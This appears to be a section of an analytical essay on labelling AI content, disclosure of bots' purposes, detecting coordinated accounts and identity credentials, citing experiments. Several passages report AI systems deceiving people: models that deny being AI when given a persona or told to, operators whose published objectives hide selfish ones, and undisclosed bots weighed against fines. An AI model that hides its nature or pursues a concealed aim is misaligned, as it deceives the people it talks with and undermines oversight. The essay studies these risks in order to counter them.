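Labels can also make unlabelled content look more trustworthy. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people judged true and false news claims, some beside AI-generated images and others beside human-made images. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims beside them, but it also reduced belief in the true claims beside them and increased belief in false claims beside human-made images. Participants seem to have treated "AI" as a sign that a claim was false.

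When some AI posts are labelled, readers can reasonably infer that an unlabelled post is more likely to be human. Suppose a forum has 50 posts by people and 50 by AI accounts, and 30 of the AI posts are labelled. AI accounts wrote 20 of the 70 unlabelled posts, or 29 percent, compared with 50 percent of all posts. Readers would be wrong, though, to assume that every unlabelled post is human or that a human post must be true. AI accounts that ignore the labelling rule benefit when others follow it, because readers are then more likely to take their unlabelled posts for human ones.

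More exact labels could reduce these mistakes. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research that compares labels about how content was made with labels warning that it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. The paper also reports that people distrust AI-labeled headlines partly because they assume that AI did all the work. Replacing "AI-generated" with a label such as "AI translated this article" would correct that assumption. A platform could also publish its estimate of how many AI posts its labels miss.

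Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off.

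Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found that after a disclosure, people may feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, because refusing it would imply that the adviser is dishonest. The pressure is weaker if the disclosure comes from somebody else or people can decide in private. A buyer probably feels less of it toward software than toward a doctor. Disclosure may also ease the conscience of the software's operator, so a company that has posted "this agent works for the seller" may feel free to instruct the agent to push harder.

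Competition can reverse this result. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) describes experimental markets in which customers could not tell whether they needed an expensive treatment or a cheap one, much like drivers at a garage. Four experts competed for four customers. Each expert could hand decisions to a language model and choose its objective, such as maximising the expert's own profit or the combined benefit to both sides. When customers could see these objectives, they favoured models with more generous ones, and self-interested experts lost business. When the objectives were hidden, the gains disappeared. The people guessing at coins had only one adviser, so although disclosure gave them a reason to be suspicious, they could not switch to a better one.

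### Operators who will not label themselves

The experiment's design ensured that the objectives disclosed in Erlei's markets were true. A real company could publish a generous objective but program its system to pursue a selfish one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the same problem and argue that disclosures of purpose should be legally binding and open to audit.

How much an operator gains by hiding a bot depends on how people respond to disclosure. Suppose a company's undisclosed bot makes 100 sales at a profit of $10 each, and disclosure would cut sales by 80 percent. Hiding the bot is worth $800. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the fine has to exceed $16,000 ($800/0.05) to make disclosure more profitable. A campaign whose chatbot persuades people equally well with an AI label gains little by removing the label and much more by hiding its aim, which Article 50(1) does not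 require it to disclose.

The developer of a language model could make concealment harder by training the model to admit that it is AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models by asking them in 20 different wordings whether they were human. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most models admitted to being AI nearly every time. Giving them a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the rate to below 50 percent in most models. When they were instructed never to admit it, every model's rate fell below 1.5 percent. Adding a rule to always disclose alongside that instruction raised the rates, but still to less than 25 percent.

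The models are older than today's, so newer ones may do better. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train this honesty into the model so that an operator cannot switch it off with a one-sentence instruction. Even then, it would help only people who think to ask, and an operator could retrain a model whose weights are public to remove it.

Hidden marks in AI-generated content have similar limits. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that taking a screenshot of an image removes the signed record of how it was made. Recognising manipulation from the outside is even harder. The interface built by Smith and colleagues took its warnings from the agent's own plan, which a dishonest operator would not share. When they asked a language model to find the tactics from the conversation alone, its agreement with two human readers was between 0.010 and 0.106, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.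 The two readers agreed only moderately with each other (0.352 to 0.486).

### Detecting coordinated accounts

Investigators look for coordinated accounts by linking those that share unusual behaviour, such as posting the same web address within seconds of each other or repeatedly appearing in the same discussions. They then compare the number of links with the number expected by chance.

The difficulty is that a large forum has so many pairs of members that some will meet repeatedly by chance. Suppose 10,000 members each comment in 20 of a forum's 1,000 discussions, chosen at random. The probability that any two members meet in five or more discussions is about 0.000024. But 10,000 members form almost 50 million pairs, so about 1,200 pairs would do so by chance. Requiring at least seven shared discussions reduces this to about one pair.

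Real members don't choose discussions at random. Two keen cyclists may meet in every discussion about bicycles, so a platform has to compare them with other cyclists. Checking which accounts often appear together would also have missed the Zurich accounts, which almost never appeared in the same discussion. Reddit would have needed other evidence to connect them, such as shared devices, network addresses or login times. Collecting more of this evidence means keeping more records about every ordinary member.

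### Credentials for agents and for people

A verifiable identifier lets an honest agent prove who is responsible for it:

1. A registry checks the operator's identity and records a public key, a long number that anyone can look up.
2. The agent signs its messages with a matching private key, which the operator keeps secret.
3. The platform checks each signature against the public key. A valid signature shows which registered agent sent the message and that nobody has altered it.

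The registry could pass on complaints like Scott Shambaugh's without naming the operator, and cancel the identifier of an agent that keeps causing damage. But a message with a valid signature can still be dishonest, and an unsigned one could come from a person or from an agent posing as one. An agent that uses the same key everywhere also lets companies link its owner's activity across websites, though a separate key for each site would reduce this.

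Proof-of-personhood credentials let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. In a typical design, an issuer checks, perhaps with a passport or an iris scan, that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, and then gives them a credential. Their phone can prove to a forum that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives a code that is always the same for that person on that forum but different on every other site, so it can limit each person to one account.

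An operator who wanted to post five reviews as five customers would then need five people's credentials. Some people would sell or rent theirs. At $20 each, a thousand credentials would cost $20,000, which is too much for someone selling a used bicycle but affordable for a government that wants to influence an election. Like Reddit's human check, a credential does not show who wrote the post.

The check for earlier enrolment can also fail. Suppose an iris scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. If each newcomer is compared with 100 million people already enrolled, the chance of at least one false match is about 10 percent. A stricter standard for a match would wrongly turn away fewer newcomers but let more people enrol twice.

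The credentials preserve anonymity only while the issuer and the websites cannot combine their records to identify people. People who lack a passport, or who don't trust the issuer with a scan of their eyes, may be shut out. If a forum allows each person only one account, someone who argues about politics under a familiar nickname cannot open a second account to ask about an illness. The forum could allow three accounts per person, but a single operator could then pose as three people.
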